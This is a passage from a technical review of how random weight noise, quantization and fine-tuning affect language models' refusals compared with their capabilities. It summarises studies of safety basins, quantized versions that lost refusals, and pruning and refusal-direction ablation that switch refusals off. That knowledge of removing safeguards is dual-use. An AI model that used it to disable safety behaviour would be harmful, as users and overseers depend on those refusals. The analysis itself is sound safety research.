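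They also statistically tested Qwen2.5-7B's safety score, using 100,000 random samples and a 1% chance of error. They concluded that more than 90% of directions leave the score unchanged at a noise level of 0.01, and more than 65% at 0.02. With so many samples, these lower limits should be close to the true shares. If so, doubling the noise raised the share of damaging directions from at most a tenth to about a third, so directions differ more than the similar curves suggest.

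The noise levels in this test don't fit the raw scores, however. In the raw scores, safety stayed at exactly 100% only up to a noise level of 0.001, and coding had fallen to zero by 0.006. Yet in this test, safety was still at 100% in nine out of ten directions at 0.01. The two results may use different units, so the 0.01 figure is a poor guide to how much noise refusals can withstand.

### Why direction matters more than distance

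Random directions did the least damage of the kinds that Chen and colleagues compared. They searched for the most damaging direction by repeatedly adjusting a weight change to raise the loss, rescaling it each time to the length of the random noise. Every ability had already collapsed at the smallest step they plotted in that direction, so this worst case doesn't distinguish safety from the other abilities.

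For fine-tuning directions, they subtracted the weights before training from the weights after it, then stretched the difference to the same length as the noise. They did this for three versions of Qwen2.5-7B:

- The developers' own long-context version, which they had trained on data similar to the original, gave a curve like that of random noise.
- One pass over Alpaca, the general instruction dataset, gave a narrower and steeper basin.
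- Ten steps of training on harmful AdvBench examples gave a direction along which all abilities vanished quickly. The model answered with phrases like "Sure, here is" and no useful content.

Chen and colleagues did find a difference between safety and capabilities when they compared two directions, one computed from examples of code with hidden security flaws and the other from examples of secure code. Earlier research had found that training on the insecure code makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The safety basin was much narrower along the insecure-code direction than along the secure-code one, while the general-knowledge basins were about equally wide. So some directions damage safety selectively, even if a randomly chosen direction is unlikely to do so.

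Measuring an update's length is a poor substitute for measuring its direction. Noise with standard deviation 0.003 on each of 7 billion weights has a length of about 251. Chen and colleagues measured update lengths of 3.14 for one Alpaca run and 0.071 for a run on harmful examples, and argue that ordinary fine-tuning therefore stays within the basin.

But the noise spreads its length over 7 billion dimensions, so it moves the model by only about 0.003 along any one direction. The Alpaca update would move the model farther than that along a sensitive direction if 0.1% of its length lay there, and the harmful update would if about 4% did. A short update can therefore do more damage than noise 80 times as long, so surviving random noise is weak evidence that a model will survive fine-tuning.

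### What a basin can guarantee

Chen and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage that any weight change can do, including the worst one. The proof uses randomized smoothing, a technique that adds random noise and studies the average result. Suppose a model has an average safety score p, between 0 and 1, when its weights receive noise of standard deviation σ. If fine-tuning then moves the weights by a distance d, and the new weights receive the same kind of noise, the average safety score is at least

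Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

This is because noise turns one model into a cloud of nearby models. Moving the centre of the cloud by much less than σ leaves most of the cloud where it was, so the average score can't change much. The formula gives the score in the worst case, where all the unsafe models lie on the side the cloud moves toward.

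Chen and colleagues use p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003 for Qwen2.5-7B. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, and a move of length 0.003 is one σ, so the result is Φ(1.28 − 1) = Φ(0.28), or 61%.

| Distance moved | Guaranteed average safety score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.001 | 83% |
| 0.003 | 61% |
| 0.01 | 2% |
| 0.071 (harmful fine-tuning) | practically 0% |
| 3.14 (Alpaca fine-tuning) | practically 0% |

The guarantee covers changes to the weights about as long as σ, but the noise is √n times longer, where n is the number of weights. For 7 billion weights, this factor is about 84,000. A basin can therefore look enormous along random directions even though the guarantee covers only tiny changes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that real fine-tuning falls outside the guaranteed region.

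Their paper also gives σ as 0.03 in one place. With that value, the guarantee for the harmful run would rise to about 14%, but the Alpaca run would still have none. The formula applies only to the average over noisy copies of a model, so it doesn't directly protect a developer who uses the fine-tuned weights without noise. The guaranteed distance grows in proportion to the width of the basin, which is why Chen and colleagues designed an optimizer that trains under Gaussian noise.

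### Refusals and capabilities side by side

*Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured safety and general ability under the same noise, as a baseline for a method of making refusals more robust. The researchers added noise to the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and, separately, to its activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing text. They scaled the activation noise to the natural spread of those values, so α = 0.1 means noise with a tenth of that spread.

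The two measures of general ability are average accuracy over 11 benchmark tasks and perplexity on ordinary text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing between, so lower perplexity means better predictions. The harmful requests come from HarmBench, a public test set, and three graders scored each answer. HarmBench's own classifier judges whether the answer carries out the request, Llama Guard 3 judges whether it is unsafe, and a keyword check looks for a refusal at the start.

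| Noise | Perplexity | Benchmark accuracy | ASR, HarmBench classifier | ASR, Llama Guard 3 | ASR, keyword check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 67.8% | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| Weights, σ = 1 | 10.4 | 64.9% | 14.7% | 11.0% | 16.3% |
| Weights, σ = 1.5 | 13.9 | 62.3% | 15.7% | 15.3% | 21.7% |
| Weights, σ = 2 | 20.8 | 59.9% | 16.7% | 22.3% | 28.3% |
| Activations, weakest | 9.6 | 65.0% | 14.2% | 12.0% | 16.5% |
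| Activations, α = 0.08 | 12.3 | 60.6% | 20.3% | 19.3% | 23.7% |
| Activations, α = 0.10 | 15.9 | 56.9% | 25.7% | 37.3% | 31.5% |
| Activations, strongest | 22.3 | 51.8% | 23.3% | 62.7% | 56.0% |

Every measure, including safety, got worse in every row. At the highest level of weight noise, the model lost between 7% and 17% of its safe answers, depending on the grader. Accuracy fell from 67.8% to 59.9%. If guessing scores 25% on these tasks, the drop is 18% of the model's accuracy above guessing, and it would be a larger share if guessing scored higher. By this comparison, weight noise damaged capabilities at least as much as refusals.

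Under the strongest activation noise, by contrast, the model lost 37% of its accuracy above the same guessing level, but 49% of its safe answers by the keyword check and 59% according to Llama Guard. Refusals may thus be more fragile than general ability under activation noise. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Shahani, Miandoab and Scheutz that also reported weaker safety guardrails under this kind of noise. However, activation noise doesn't change the weights, so it provides only indirect evidence about the curvature around them.

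This result depends on the grader. Between α = 0.10 and the strongest activation noise, ASR fell slightly by the HarmBench classifier but rose steeply by the other two graders. A likely reason is that the damaged model stopped refusing but also became worse at providing what was requested. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2-7B-Instruct under weight noise. At σ = 2, its ASR fell from 29.7% to 24.9% by the HarmBench classifier, but rose from 30.7% to 39.0% by Llama Guard and from 33.3% to 39.9% by the keyword check.

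### Why the studies disagree

Peng and colleagues found that capabilities declined gradually, while Chen and colleagues found basins. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to scoring, because they had the model generate full answers and they say the earlier tests used the probabilities of given answers. Their own likelihood curve is smooth, which supports this explanation.

Scoring may not fully explain the difference, because MMLU should have thresholds too. It normally counts each answer as right or wrong, even when the choice depends on probabilities. The spread of the model's margins probably also matters. Llama 2 is an older, weaker model that may get many exam questions right by only a small margin. Its refusals of blunt AdvBench requests are likely to be much more uniform, in which case they would fail at similar noise levels.

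The choice of requests could also explain why Liu and colleagues saw no flat region for safety. Both groups looked for refusal phrases, but Peng and colleagues measured an ASR of 0.38% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on AdvBench, while Liu and colleagues measured 13.3% for the same model on HarmBench. The system prompts may have differed, but HarmBench seems to contain more requests that the model only just refuses, and noise would flip those refusals first. Liu and colleagues could also have missed a flat region closer to the original weights, because even their lowest level of weight noise raised perplexity by 26%.

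Noise levels are hard to compare across the papers. Suppose the typical weight in a layer is 0.02, a plausible size for these models. Chen and colleagues' noise level of 0.006, at which Qwen lost all its coding ability, is then 30% of the length of the layer's weight vector, close to the α = 0.25 at which one of Peng and colleagues' noisy models wrote about viruses. Liu and colleagues don't state the unit of their σ. It can't be a plain standard deviation, because noise of size 2 would be 100 times the typical weight and leave the model useless.

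Normalization could change which behaviour fails first. In a layer where the typical weight is 0.005, noise of 0.006 is larger than the weights, while Peng and colleagues' method would still change that layer by the same percentage as any other. A behaviour that relies on layers with small weights would therefore look more fragile in Chen and colleagues' test than in Peng and colleagues'. Neither group tried both kinds of noise on the same model, so the size of this effect is unknown.

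Chen and colleagues gave all three of their models the same tests and the same kind of noise, so these differences don't explain the narrow safety basin they found in Mistral. The most likely cause is something about the Mistral model itself, such as how its developers trained it to refuse. If safety training always made refusals unusually sensitive to random noise, Llama and Qwen should have had narrow safety basins too.

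## Does quantization remove refusals before capabilities?

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. Developers usually release open models with 16-bit weights, and people who run them on their own computers often choose 4-bit versions. Like random noise, quantization moves every weight a little. In most tests at four bits or more, refusals and capabilities both hold up fairly well. But some 4-bit versions answered many requests that the original model refused, while their ordinary text looked as good as the original's.

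### How much noise is four bits?

The simplest method rounds every weight to the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, write it as

Q(w) = s · round((w − z)/s) + z

where s is the distance between grid points and z shifts the grid. Software usually splits the weights into small groups and chooses s for each group separately, so that one very large weight coarsens the grid only for its own group.

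Suppose the weights have a standard deviation of 0.02 and the largest in a group is 0.056, which is typical for a group of 128. A four-bit grid centred on zero uses 15 of the 16 available values, from −7 to 7, so the step is 0.056/7 = 0.008. Rounding moves a weight by at most half a step. If the errors spread evenly over that range, their standard deviation is the step divided by √12, or about 0.0023.

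| Bits | Step | Typical error | Error relative to typical weight | Average loss rise, with 4 bits as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0004 | 0.0001 | 0.6% | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.0037 | 0.0011 | 5% | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.0080 | 0.0023 | 12% | 1 |
| 3 | 0.0187 | 0.0054 | 27% | 5.4 |
| 2 | 0.0560 | 0.0162 | 81% | 49 |

The last column uses the quadratic formula, in which the average rise in loss grows with the square of the error. Qwen2.5-7B still had an average safety score of 90% under random noise of 0.003. If rounding behaved like random noise, 8-bit storage should not affect refusals, 4-bit storage should remove a few at most, and 3-bit storage should start to damage the whole model.

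Safety training may move a typical weight by much less than the grid step of 0.008, but plain rounding still preserves the shift on average. Suppose safety training raises a weight by 0.0005. The old and new values round to the same grid point 15 times out of 16. The other time, the rounded weight jumps a whole step of 0.008, so the average change is still 0.0005. Rounding also adds noise to the shift, but if refusals depend on many weights together, much of that noise should cancel out. This weakens the idea that rounding simply erases safety training, an explanation researchers have also given for why quantization can bring back unlearned knowledge.

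### Calibration text shapes the error

Unlike plain rounding, the popular 4-bit methods GPTQ and AWQ use sample text, called calibration data, and aim to keep each layer's output on that text close to the original. For a layer with weights W, quantized weights Q(W), and calibration inputs X, this means making ‖WX − Q(W)X‖² small. GPTQ rounds weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the error so far. AWQ scales up the weights that multiply the largest calibration inputs before rounding, so that rounding changes these weights proportionally less.

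A hypothetical layer with two weights shows how this could harm refusals. Both weights are 0.0115, the grid step is 0.008, and the output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In the calibration text, both inputs are always 1. In harmful requests, the first input is 1 and the second is −1.

| | w₁ | w₂ | Output on calibration text | Output on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0115 | 0.0115 | 0.023 | 0 |
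| Plain rounding | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0 |
| GPTQ | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.024 | −0.008 |

GPTQ lowers w₁ by 0.0035 and adds 0.0035 to w₂ to compensate. That makes w₂ 0.015, which rounds up to 0.016. The error falls from 0.007 to 0.001 on calibration text but rises from 0 to 0.008 on harmful requests.

GPTQ therefore pushes rounding error toward directions in weight space that the calibration text doesn't use, rather than in a random direction. Real harmful requests share most of their vocabulary and grammar with ordinary text, so calibration will often protect both. But Wee and colleagues calibrate on 128 samples from Wikipedia, which contains hardly any requests or refusals, and the objective gives no special weight to the difference between refusing and complying.

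Two other common formats, GGUF and NF4, need no calibration data in their standard form. GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a program for running models on personal computers. Its quantization levels have names such as Q4_K_M, where the number is the approximate bits per weight. NF4 is a 4-bit grid with more points near zero, where most weights lie.

### Steady text, missing refusals

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports the largest losses. Kadadekar tested 51 combinations of model and quantization format, using six models with roughly 1 to 7 billion weights: two sizes of Llama 3.2, two sizes of Qwen2.5, Mistral 7B and Phi-2. The search was for versions whose refusals fell by at least 10 points from the baseline while text quality improved or fell by no more than 2 points.

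Nine versions fit this description, and their refusals fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the nine were among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions. The largest drop was in Llama 3.2 1B with GPTQ, where refusals fell by 68 points while the quality score rose by 8.5. Both 4-bit versions of the smaller Qwen model lost quality as well as safety.

Kadadekar also had another model, Gemma 3, judge which answers were refusals. The table gives the largest change by its count.

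| Format | Largest change in judged refusals (points) | Versions with steady text but lost refusals |
|---|---|---|
| GGUF Q8_0 | 2.6 | 0 of 4 |
| GGUF Q6_K | 1.8 | 0 of 6 |
| GGUF Q5_K_M | 2.7 | 0 of 6 |
| GGUF Q4_K_M | 2.7 | 0 of 6 |
| GGUF Q3_K_S | 8.2 | 1 of 6 |
| GGUF Q2_K | 16.4 | 1 of 6 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 56.8 | 3 of 5 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 51.4 | 4 of 6 |

The largest change was about 20 times greater for AWQ than for Q4_K_M. If only the size of the rounding error mattered, the three 4-bit formats should have done similar damage. Q4_K_M averages somewhat more than four bits per weight, but even the 3-bit GGUF level did much less harm than AWQ or GPTQ.

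Kadadekar then looked for an explanation inside the 16-bit, AWQ and GPTQ versions. The neurons that responded most differently to harmful and harmless requests (the top 5% in each layer examined) received 1.39 times as much quantization error as the rest. This could make refusals fragile without any extra sharpness, because with the same curvature, an error 1.39 times as large raises the loss about 1.9 times as much. But the imbalance was no greater in the versions that lost their refusals than in the others, so it doesn't explain why only some versions lost them.

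Quantization barely turned the refusal direction, a pattern of activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Its cosine similarity to the original stayed above 0.97 (1 means the same direction) in every quantized version. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the signal could still have weakened. Changes in the model's confidence and in the uncertainty of its first word didn't predict the failures either.

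These results don't establish that refusals fail before capabilities. The quality scores measure how closely an answer resembles a reference text and how coherent it is. A model could keep those scores while getting worse at arithmetic or coding. Kadadekar also ran two knowledge exams but left them out of the comparison.

Some of the losses may also have causes other than rounding. Phi-2 never had safety training, so its 55-point drop under GPTQ isn't a loss of trained-in refusals. Both 4-bit versions of Llama 3.2 1B gained more than 8 points in text quality, which is an odd result for rounding. Kadadekar used different software for GGUF, AWQ and GPTQ, and differences in prompt formatting could have changed both quality and refusals. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, confirmed the drops in refusals, but that doesn't show what caused them.

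### Most larger models keep their English refusals

In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) tested AWQ and GPTQ on Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. On HEx-PHI, a set of harmful English prompts, the 4-bit versions' attack success rates differed from the originals' by at most 2.3 points. In Korean and Arabic, the share of safe answers fell in all 12 comparisons, by between 1 and 17 points. Some of this drop may come from nonsensical answers, which don't count as safe.

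In one case, a capability failed before refusals did. Llama-3.1-8B quantized with GPTQ fell from 76.5% to 34.7% on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice exam that tests knowledge of safety rather than refusals. Models that Wee and colleagues had ruined by quantizing too coarsely scored about as badly. However, the quantized Llama's attack success rate on HEx-PHI rose only from 9.7% to 11.0%. The model may have lost the ability to pick an answer letter rather than the knowledge itself, but either would be a loss of capability.

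*Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii et al., 2025) measured safety and a capability in the same quantized versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The safety score is the share of answers to 1,067 provocative questions that a judge model rated safe. The capability score is the share of factual questions the model answered correctly after reading one relevant passage and two distracting ones. Besides AWQ, the study used QUIK, which leaves the most important weights unrounded, and QUIP# and AQLM, which round several weights together.

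| Version | Llama, safe | Llama, correct | Mistral, safe | Mistral, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 93.1% | 68.4% | 84.8% | 71.8% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 89.5% | 67.2% | 83.1% | 70.8% |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 93.3% | 65.5% | 76.4% | 51.9% |
| QUIP#, 4-bit | 84.4% | 66.6% | 79.5% | 69.8% |
| AQLM, 2-bit | 89.0% | 65.3% | 77.9% | 67.9% |
| QUIP#, 2-bit | 84.3% | 61.7% | 70.1% | 68.6% |

The order depends on both the quantization method and the model. QUIK reduced the tested capability more than safety in both models, while 4-bit QUIP# reduced safety more. Llama with 2-bit AQLM lost 4% of its safe answers and 5% of its correct ones. These percentages may understate the safety loss, because a version of Llama whose refusals had been deliberately removed still scored 63% on safety. If that is the floor, the safety drop is 14% of the available range. On this scale, safety fell more than the capability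 in four of Llama's five quantized versions, though most of the drops at four bits are still modest.

Human raters checked some of the Llama answers. With 2-bit QUIP#, the share they rated safe fell from 90.6% to 78.8%. Unsafe answers rose from 7.4% to 13.5%, and gibberish or repetitive ones rose from 0.7% to 6.3%. So about half of the drop in safe answers was due to broken text rather than unsafe answers.

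Some models refused slightly more harmful requests after quantization without calibration data. In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) quantized six models with NF4 and tested them on 313 harmful requests. Refusals rose from 75.4% to 78.9% in Qwen3-8B and from 70.6% to 72.8% in Qwen3-4B. In the other four models, they rose by less or stayed at zero. Each increase was 11 requests or fewer, so chance could explain them, but there is no sign that refusals collapsed.

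One of the six models was a copy of Qwen3-4B edited to remove its refusals. It gave harmful answers to 90.4% of the requests before rounding and 87.5% after. Rounding left most of the edit's effect in place, as the averaging argument above would predict for a small change spread over many weights.

Prosvirnin and colleagues also estimated which words each model was close to using before it began to answer. In three of the Qwen models, words associated with compliance became relatively more common on harmful requests after quantization to four bits, although refusals didn't fall. Perhaps quantization shrank the margin by which the models refused, but not enough to make them comply. However, words associated with compliance also appear in polite refusals, so this is weak evidence.

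Individual refusals can still fail under NF4. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) gives an example in which Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct refused to write a phishing template at 16 bits but wrote one at 4 bits. One example doesn't show how often this happens, since a few requests will always be close to the boundary between refusal and compliance.

### Attack rates that include more than rounding

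*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; a different group from the Chen and colleagues who measured basins) reports much higher attack success rates (ASR). The original Llama-2-7B-Chat has an ASR of 0.3% and its 4-bit AWQ version 42.4%, but only the second figure comes from a decoding attack, which varies how the model picks its words until it gives a harmful answer. Under the same attack, the original model's ASR was already 25.1%, so quantization added about 17 points, not 42. Across the six settings listed in the paper, it added between 5 and 17 points.

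The 8-bit version was almost as bad, at 39.1%. In the worked example, going from four bits to eight makes the rounding error 18 times smaller and the average rise in loss about 330 times smaller. If refusals were failing because the error was too large for a sharp loss surface, 8-bit storage should have prevented nearly all of the damage, so something else in the setup probably contributed. A separate experiment in the same paper found a more plausible pattern for AWQ, with ASR rising as precision fell, from 10.5% at eight bits to 17.4% at four, 29.5% at three and 38.6% at two.

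The other three methods in the main comparison fine-tune the model as well as round it. With ten harmful examples as assisting data, their ASRs for Llama at four bits ranged from 71% to 85%, but the 16-bit model reached 50% after fine-tuning on ten harmful examples without rounding. With harmless data, the three methods had ASRs of 17% to 42%. There is no matching figure for a 16-bit model, so the effect of rounding can't be separated from that of fine-tuning.

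### Rounding with refusals in mind

Chen, Zhang and colleagues also propose a repair. They give the same prompts to the original and the quantized model, then train the quantized model to prefer the original's answers. They update only the weights that seem most important for safety, scoring each by the size of the weight times its gradient.

| Share of weights updated | ASR after repair |
|---|---|
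| None | 42.2% |
| 20% | 13.9% |
| 40% | 5.5% |
| 60% | 1.8% |
| 100% | 1.6% |

Updating a fifth of the weights removed most of the damage, but repairing all of it required updating more than half. Refusals could still depend on only a few directions, because a single direction in weight space can involve every weight.

A simpler remedy keeps the important weights at 16 bits and rounds the rest to 4 bits. Al Hakim and colleagues score each weight by its squared gradient on harmful requests minus its squared gradient on ordinary instructions, add a similar score for fairness, and keep the top 60%. This gives up much of the memory saving, since the average is 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of safe answers to Korean requests was 9.6% with ordinary AWQ and 66.1% with this method. The original 16-bit model scored only 15.2%, so preserving some of its weights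 can't explain the whole increase. The method must also have changed the model's behaviour in some other way.

Wee and colleagues quantized Llama-3.1-8B's weights and activations to four bits with the usual objective of matching each layer's output. This lowered the model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, by 6.0 points and its SafetyBench score by 5.4. They then changed the objective, adjusting the model before rounding to keep its word probabilities close to those of the safety-trained model and away from those of the pretrained one. At the same bit width and with the same Wikipedia samples, this recovered 2.9 points on SafetyBench and 0.5 on MMLU. *Q-realign* (2026) uses the quantization step to restore safety that earlier fine-tuning had removed.

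### Sharp refusals or missing calibration data?

Sharpness alone doesn't explain the worst failures well. It predicts that damage should grow with the size of the quantization error, but Kadadekar's 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ versions lost far more refusals than the 2-bit GGUF versions. Calibration text without refusals would explain this difference, and also why NF4 did so little harm.

Calibration can't be the whole explanation either. AWQ and GPTQ left English refusals almost unchanged in Al Hakim and colleagues' three models, and Kadadekar doesn't name the calibration text behind the failures. The larger losses in Korean and Arabic could be explained by mostly English calibration text, but also by the models refusing less firmly in those languages to begin with, as Llama's 15% rate of safe answers in Korean suggests. Wee and colleagues improved safety without adding any refusals to the calibration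 text, so the objective matters as well as the data.

A direct test would be to quantize the same model twice with GPTQ, at the same number of bits, adding harmful requests and refusals to the calibration text only the second time. If refusals survived only the second time, their absence from the usual calibration text would explain why they are lost. If refusals failed both times while mathematical ability remained intact, they would have to be more sensitive than mathematical ability or have smaller margins. Wee and colleagues left the effect of calibration data to future work, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues varied the data only for methods that also fine-tune the model.

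Even if calibration is the cause, the geometry of refusals would still matter. GPTQ can shift errors onto refusals only if refusals depend on directions that ordinary text barely uses. Refusals and capabilities must then be sensitive to partly separate directions, but refusals don't have to be sharper than capabilities.

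## Does safety depend on fewer directions in weight space than capabilities do?

The hypothesis requires refusals and capabilities to be sensitive to partly separate directions in weight space, and refusals to depend on fewer directions than capabilities do. Several groups have switched off refusals by changing a small part of a model, but this supports the second requirement only if an ordinary skill of similar scope is harder to switch off.

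### Three meanings of "low-dimensional"

Researchers call safety low-dimensional for three different reasons:

- Safety training may change the model by a low-rank update.
- Refusals may rely on a small share of the individual weights.
- Refusals may depend on a single direction in the model's activations.

Rank is a property of matrices, which hold most of a model's weights. If training changes a matrix W by ΔW, the rank of ΔW is the smallest number of matrices, each a column of numbers times a row of numbers, that add up to ΔW. A rank-one change to a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns takes 8,192 numbers to describe instead of 16.8 million. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a fine-tuning method that saves memory by allowing only low-rank changes.

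A low-rank change to a weight matrix can alter every weight. For example, adding 1 to every entry is a rank-one change. A change to very few weights can also have full rank. Adding 1 to each diagonal entry of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix is a change of rank 4,096, although it leaves 99.98% of the entries unchanged.

The hypothesis is about how many directions in weight space would steeply raise the refusal loss if the trained model were moved along them. Neither property measures that number. An update of any rank moves the model along a single line in weight space, and the rank describes the change that training made.

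If a model's refusals depend on one direction in its activations, a low-rank weight edit can stop them. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a vector of several thousand numbers called the residual stream. Suppose the model refuses when this vector has a large component along a unit direction r. We can stop a weight matrix W from writing to r by replacing it with W − r rᵀW, which is a rank-one change. But a rank-one edit that stops refusals doesn't show that they depend on one activation direction, since the edit could work in another way.

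But one activation direction can correspond to many directions in weight space. Adding r uᵀ to W changes what the matrix writes along r, and u can be any vector with one entry per input, so a matrix with 4,096 inputs has 4,096 independent choices of u. Llama-2-7B has two matrices per layer that write to the residual stream, with 4,096 and 11,008 inputs, which gives about 483,000 independent choices across its 32 layers. Only a few of these would matter if the inputs were nearly the same for every harmful request, but finding r doesn't show that they are.

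### Weights that matter only for safety

The claim that safety occupies a small part of a model comes largely from *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* by Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024). They scored each weight in Llama-2-7B-Chat by multiplying it by its gradient and taking the absolute value, which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. Each weight got one score for the model's refusals of 420 AdvBench requests and another for its answers to ordinary instructions. They then selected the weights that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary answers.

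Setting fewer than 3% of the weights to zero in this way raised the ASR from 0 to over 90%. Average accuracy on six language tasks stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally. Guessing would score about 37.5%, because three of the tasks have two options and three normally have four, so a drop to 50% would remove almost 40% of the model's accuracy above guessing.

A second method separated refusals from ordinary ability more cleanly by removing output directions instead of individual weights. For each matrix, Wei and colleagues found the directions that carried most of the output during refusals and during ordinary answers. They removed the six strongest refusal directions, except for any part that overlapped with the 96 strongest ordinary ones. The attack success rate (ASR) rose to 71% on plain requests and 97% on requests with an adversarial suffix (a string of text optimized to defeat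 refusals), while accuracy stayed at 58%. Overall, removing fewer than 100 of a matrix's 4,096 directions, or about 2.5%, was enough to weaken refusals.

When the researchers removed the top-scoring safety weights without excluding the shared part, accuracy fell to about 35%. Removing only the strongest refusal direction from each matrix lowered it to 38%. Both scores are close to guessing, so the parts of the model that refusals rely on most are also necessary for language in general.

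The 3% and 2.5% figures therefore cover only what refusals don't share with ordinary answers. Refusals could depend on many more directions in total. Even 3% of this model is about 200 million weights. Wei and colleagues note that their method would work for other behaviours, but they applied it only to safety and general utility. A narrow skill such as translating into French might also depend on a small part of the model that ordinary answers don't use.

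Fine-tuning could still remove refusals when the safety weights couldn't move. The researchers froze the weights with the highest safety scores and then trained the rest on harmless Alpaca examples:

| Share of weights frozen | ASR after 10 examples | ASR after 50 | ASR after 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

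Freezing two-thirds of the model did not protect refusals, though it should have if they depended only on a small, fixed set of weights. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the old safety mechanism. The unfrozen weights could still move in directions that made refusals fail.

### One refusal direction or several?

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a refusal direction in each of 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. They computed it as the difference between the average activations on 128 harmful requests and on 128 harmless ones. Erasing this direction stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, such as a question about the benefits of yoga. The equivalent rank-one edit to each matrix raised Qwen 7B's attack success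 rate on HarmBench from 7.0% to 79.2%. With the same edit, Llama-2 7B reached 79.9% without its system prompt but 22.6% with it.

Later experiments found more than one direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of requests that are harmful, too vague, or beyond what the model can do. The cosine similarity between them was typically 0.4 to 0.6 (0 means perpendicular). Erasing the safety direction removed most safety refusals but left roughly 30% to 50% of the refusals in the vague and impossible categories. But adding any of the 11 directions made the model refuse more requests of every kind.

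*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) also describes several directions that each suppress refusals and barely affect one another, though each further direction found has a weaker effect. Safety refusals therefore seem to depend on a handful of activation directions. This doesn't show whether a comparable skill depends on more, or how many weight-space directions lie behind each activation direction.

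### Where the steep directions lie

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, came closer to measuring steepness in weight space. They trained a simple classifier to separate safe from unsafe answers using the model's final activations, then ranked neurons by how closely their output matched the direction the classifier had learned. Changing the top-ranked neurons, fewer than 0.5% of the total, in the most damaging way produced over 80% of the worst-case rise in the alignment loss, which measures how strongly the model prefers safe answers. Changing the same number of randomly chosen neurons produced a much smaller rise. They used this result to choose which weights their optimizer, ShaPO, should protect.

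In a model the size of Llama-3-8B, 0.5% of the neurons is about 2,300 neurons, whose output weights alone number 9.4 million. The damage is also less concentrated than the 80% suggests. For a small step of length ρ, the worst-case rise in loss is roughly

ρ‖g‖ + ½ρ²λmax

where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient and λmax is the top eigenvalue. If the slope term dominates, a group of neurons that holds 64% of the squared gradient produces 80% of the rise, because √0.64 = 0.8. In that case the result would describe the slope of the loss and not its curvature. Yang and colleagues also give no matching figure for a capability, and a classifier trained to recognise correct answers might pick out an equally small group.

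The "narrow safety basin" in *AsFT* comes from comparing two individual directions in Llama-2-7B. The alignment direction runs from the weights before safety training to the weights after it, and the harmful direction comes from fine-tuning on 10 to 500 harmful examples. The model stayed safe over much longer moves along the alignment direction than along the harmful one.

Some of this asymmetry follows from how the two directions were defined. The harmful direction comes from training that removes refusals, while moving forward along the alignment direction continues the change that safety training made. Moving backward along it eventually reaches the model from before safety training, so it can't stay safe indefinitely. The comparison also covers only two directions. Nearly all random directions are perpendicular to the alignment direction too, and Peng and colleagues found that models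 still refuse after sizeable moves along those. The experiment therefore shows that some perpendicular directions are dangerous, but not how many.

The paper's cosine measurements are hard to interpret. The harmful direction had an average cosine of 0.0006 with the alignment direction, compared with 0.0085 for a random direction. The researchers take this as evidence that harmful updates are unusually close to perpendicular to alignment. But two random directions in a space of 7 billion dimensions should have a cosine of only about 0.00001, so the random baseline probably comes from much smaller blocks of weights or from a different kind of random direction. Unless we know which, it's unclear whether 0.0006 is unusually low.

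### Do the directions that carry safety carry anything else?

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether safety has its own directions in the weights of two Llama and three Qwen models. For each weight matrix, they took the difference between the base model and the developers' safety-trained version, then ranked the directions of that difference by size. They fine-tuned the safety-trained model on 20,000 mathematics problems to get a useful update, and separately on 4,000 harmful answers to get a harmful one. They then kept only the part of each update that lay in the largest of these directions and measured how much of the update's effect remained.

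If the alignment directions were specific to safety, they should preserve the harmful update's effect much better than the useful update's. The table gives the share of each full update's effect that remained when the researchers kept half of the directions. The useful update's effect is the rise in school mathematics accuracy, and the harmful update's effect is the rise in harmfulness score on a 1-to-5 scale.

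| Model | Useful, alignment directions | Useful, random directions | Harmful, alignment directions | Harmful, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 52% | 39% | 56% | 43% |
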